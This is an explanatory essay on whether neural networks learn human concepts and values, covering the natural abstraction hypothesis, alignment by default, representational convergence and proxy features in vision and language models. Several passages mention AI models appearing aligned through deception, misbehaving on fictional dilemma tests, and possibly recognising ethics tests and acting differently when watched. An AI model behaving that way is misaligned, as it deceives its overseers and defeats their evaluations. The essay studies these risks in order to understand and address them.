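If networks tend to form the right concepts anyway, choosing between a few candidates might be enough. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed a reason to expect this, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. It combines three claims:

1. The world abstracts well. Most of the details of a thing have no noticeable effect far away, so a short summary is enough to predict how it affects other things.
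2. Different minds that need to make such predictions will converge on the same summaries.
3. The concepts people ordinarily use are approximately these summaries.

AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, gives the example of a wheel. Describing every atom in it would take more than 10²⁶ numbers, but a handful, such as its size and how fast it turns, are enough to predict how it affects a car. "Far away" can mean distant in space, in subject matter, or in a chain of causes.

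One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, machines might converge on concepts that people don't have. The faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found would be a small case of this, since networks with different designs can learn the same ones.

The hypothesis is also more plausible for some concepts than for others. AISafety.info doubts that a specific moral doctrine, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, is a natural abstraction, but thinks niceness or corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction) might be. It acknowledges that nobody has yet found a good technical definition of the hypothesis, which makes it hard to test.

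### Alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) asks whether ordinary training could produce a system with human values without any special technique. He begins with a perfect simulation of every molecule in some people. The simulation must contain their values, since it predicts everything they do, but nobody could locate them in it. He considers neural networks more promising because they often represent a concept such as "tree" with a single unit or direction. He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict the world would represent human values in a similarly simple way.

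The next step is to train a system on data about what people want, and let it use the representations it already has. This data is a proxy for people's values. But if the system's representation of those values is simple and fits the data well, training may lead the system to use it. The system would then be using real human values as a proxy for the imperfect data.

Whether this happens depends on how good the data is. Suppose that people's real values predict 90% of the ratings in a dataset, while a model of how raters fill in the form predicts 98%. In 20 ratings, we would expect 2 errors from the first and 0.4 from the second, a difference that could easily be chance. In 10,000 ratings, we would expect 1,000 and 200, and training will strongly favour the model of the raters. For a system to learn human values, the data must therefore be good enough to identify those values but too poor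 to identify the process that produced the ratings. Wentworth warns that data of this intermediate quality may not exist.

Even if the system had a simple representation of values, he gave this path only a 10 to 20% chance. Multiplying that by 70% gives 7 to 14%, consistent with his overall estimate of about 10%. He expected the main failure to be deception, meaning that people would keep adjusting systems until they looked aligned, whether or not they were.

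Wentworth has since said that the 70% was for the things people care about, such as trees and other people, and that he is less sure about values themselves. He has also agreed with the further objection that a capable system will have many concepts close to human values, such as what people say they value or what they approve of when asked. The more of these there are, the more likely one of them is to fit the ratings better than human values do.

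### Confused concepts and alien ones

Early discussions of the hypothesis treated the texture bias of ImageNet networks as evidence against it, because shape seems a more natural way to recognise objects. Defenders replied by citing a curve, sketched by Olah, of how easy models are to understand at different levels of capability. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones lie in a valley of confused abstractions, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer, but beyond that level the concepts may become alien.

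The later results on shape partly support this, since CLIP and DINOv2 use the overall arrangement of an object much more than older classifiers do. Defenders also blamed training on still pictures, arguing that people learned to notice shape because they live among moving things. But DINOv2 learned from still pictures, so motion can't be essential. Other evidence doesn't fit the curve. Zimmermann and colleagues found that single units in larger networks were no easier to understand, and CLIP's highest-scoring "bedroom" pictures still looked like static.

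Systems whose concepts are alien to humans matter more for safety. In one thought experiment, a system predicts a philosopher's words by simulating quantum fields. Its predictions are perfect in training, so there are no errors for training to correct. After the philosopher leaves the room, what the system treats as his approval depends on what it was tracking, which might have been the sound waves in one part of the room. A sceptic replied that such a system would have had to become very good at reading people's opinions from its simulation. The example shows that perfect prediction doesn't guarantee a shared concept, but not that real systems will be like this, because no computer could run the simulation, and limited computing power is one of Wentworth's reasons for expecting abstractions.

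*Natural Categories Update*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the optimistic side. It cites textual inversion, a technique that needs only a few pictures of an object or style to find a matching point in an image generator's internal space. If concepts are that easy to point to, explaining what we mean to an AI system may not be the hard part. The essay accepts that a system could still exploit flaws in a concept when optimising for it. One reader added that a network trained on human data has good reason to learn human concepts, but a system such as MuZero, which learns games by playing against itself, has much less.

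### Whether different models converge

If different minds converge on the same concepts, different networks should too. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they do. For each item in a collection, one of their measures finds the nearest neighbours in two networks' activation spaces and calculates the share that appear in both. More capable language models, though trained only on text, agreed more closely with vision networks. But the best scores were only around .16, so about five in six neighbours were different.

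Maria Brbić's laboratory in Lausanne later examined what such scores mean, in a study described in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* Some measures give high scores to unrelated networks when there are many units and few test items, so larger networks can seem to converge when they haven't. After correcting for this, the team found that most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but different networks still tended to place the same items close together. This suggests that networks group similar things together, but it is far from showing that they share a set of concepts.

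*An ontology of representations* raises a different objection. Nearly all models learn from the same human-scale world, recorded with human instruments and described using human theories, so they may be converging on features of those records rather than on the structure of reality. That would be partly good news for anyone who wants AI systems to have human concepts, but the convergence could then fail wherever the records are sparse.

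*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, posted on LessWrong in May 2026, is mainly about this kind of limit. It compares concepts to the bodies of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately into similar shapes because both animals have to swim fast. The similarity also depends on both having a spine, and squid, which live in the same water without one, look quite different. Minds should likewise converge when they have similar data, purposes and constraints, and may diverge when any of these change.

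The essay's main example is the adversarial pictures that fool ordinary classifiers. Stanislav Fort trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once, and the alterations that fooled these networks made sense to people. For instance, the alteration that made a network classify a cloud as a mountain added a dark outline and used the cloud's white areas as snow. A network trained on ordinary pictures could therefore learn a human-like concept of a mountain, but only with an added constraint on how it processed the pictures.

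This account explains the adversarial results better than the claim that all capable minds converge, but it predicts less, because almost any pattern of agreement and disagreement fits it unless someone specifies beforehand which constraints matter. One critic replied that the important pressures, to predict well and to use few resources, are nearly universal, and that convergence that depends on more than these is too weak to be interesting.

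### Having a concept and acting on it

Arguments about proxies often combine three questions that need separate evidence: whether a system represents the intended concept, whether that concept drives its behaviour, and whether it still does so when the inputs change. Hibbard's reply to Yudkowsky answered only the first. The natural abstraction hypothesis is also mostly about representation, and Wentworth needed a further argument to draw conclusions about behaviour.

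In the Waterbirds dataset, where 95% of the training pictures showed birds against their usual background, a simple classifier on CLIP's features had a worst-group accuracy of 61.6%. A method that finishes by retraining only the last layer, using equal numbers of all four combinations of bird type and background, reached 91.3%. The earlier layers must therefore have contained plenty of information about the birds, but the simple classifier relied on the background instead.

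Even evidence that a network represents a concept needs careful interpretation. *Probing the Probes* compared the directions researchers usually fit for a concept with directions deliberately fitted to things that only tend to appear alongside it. The usual directions often classified pictures accurately while relying heavily on those correlated things.

A network that handles one change in its inputs may still fail under another. Zaazou and Thomas replaced their averaged vectors with two arbitrary ones, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds, and trained the network to produce them regardless of background. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.2% on artificial pictures like those in training, but 11.7% on real photographs. The network had learned to ignore the pasted backgrounds without learning a usable concept of either kind of bird.

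Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar gap in language models. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), they tested older versions of Claude on fictional dilemmas in which the model could misbehave. Training on cases like those in the test improved the model's score but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

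The failed transfer suggests that direct training taught the model something narrower than good conduct, much as an image classifier can learn the background instead of the object. The success of the advice training suggests that the model already had many of the relevant concepts and needed to connect them to its own choices. But both conclusions are inferred from behaviour, and a model that had learned to recognise tests of its ethics could produce some of the same results. Telling the difference would require examining its internal features or observing it in situations that it doesn't recognise as tests.

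### From birds to moral concepts

Proxies can arise outside vision too, because training favours any feature that scores well on the examples. A system rewarded for answers that people rate as honest could learn honesty, or it could learn what sounds honest to a rater. The vision results should carry over in this respect, but the size of the effects should not. CLIP's worst-group accuracy of 24.5% reflects an artificial dataset with no exceptions, and there is no reason to expect a similar figure for a language model's concept of harm.

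Language models have one clear advantage over image classifiers. People often write about smiles that hide misery and kind acts with selfish motives, whereas ImageNet has no labels that separate a smile from happiness. Training on this writing strongly favours representing the difference. If such a model fails, it is more likely that it has the right concept but something else drives its behaviour.

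Moral concepts may also be harder to learn. "Human values" is more abstract than "dog" because it requires a concept of a person and of what it means for a person to want something. *Value generalisation 2*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, adds that observations of the world can correct mistakes about facts but not about values. A system with a poor concept of a dog will make bad predictions about dogs, but one with a poor concept of a good life may still predict everything correctly. It could even stop using the concept of a human if another way of describing the world gave better predictions.

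The same essay argues that moral judgement depends on noticing what a description leaves out. It adapts the story of Diogenes, who mocked Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped by holding up a plucked chicken. In the essay's version, Claude Fable 5 was asked about someone who held up a "small pale" being by the neck and argued that it was too stupid to be human. The model insisted that the being was human, without mentioning that it might be a chicken. This is a single prompt, and many people who read only that description would make the same mistake. But it shows how a model can reason sensibly about the wrong features, like the classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the photos.

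People also disagree about whether moral concepts are natural. In the replies to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader argued that human ideas of good come from our history as social primates who cooperate in large groups. Human cultures would then share these ideas, but intelligent hive insects might not. Another reader answered that this confuses instincts with concepts, since people can understand perfect selfishness and perfect altruism without being inclined to either. If that is right, a language model could learn our moral concepts without our evolutionary history, but learning them would not make it motivated to act on them.

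Testing may be the hardest part to carry over from image classifiers to AI alignment. A landbird on water is clearly still a landbird, so researchers can create many pictures in which the bird and background conflict and know the right label for each. They can do the same for simple moral cases, such as a flattering lie that a rater would enjoy. But when thoughtful people disagree about a decision, or nobody can foresee its consequences, researchers would have no agreed label to distinguish the intended concept from its proxy.
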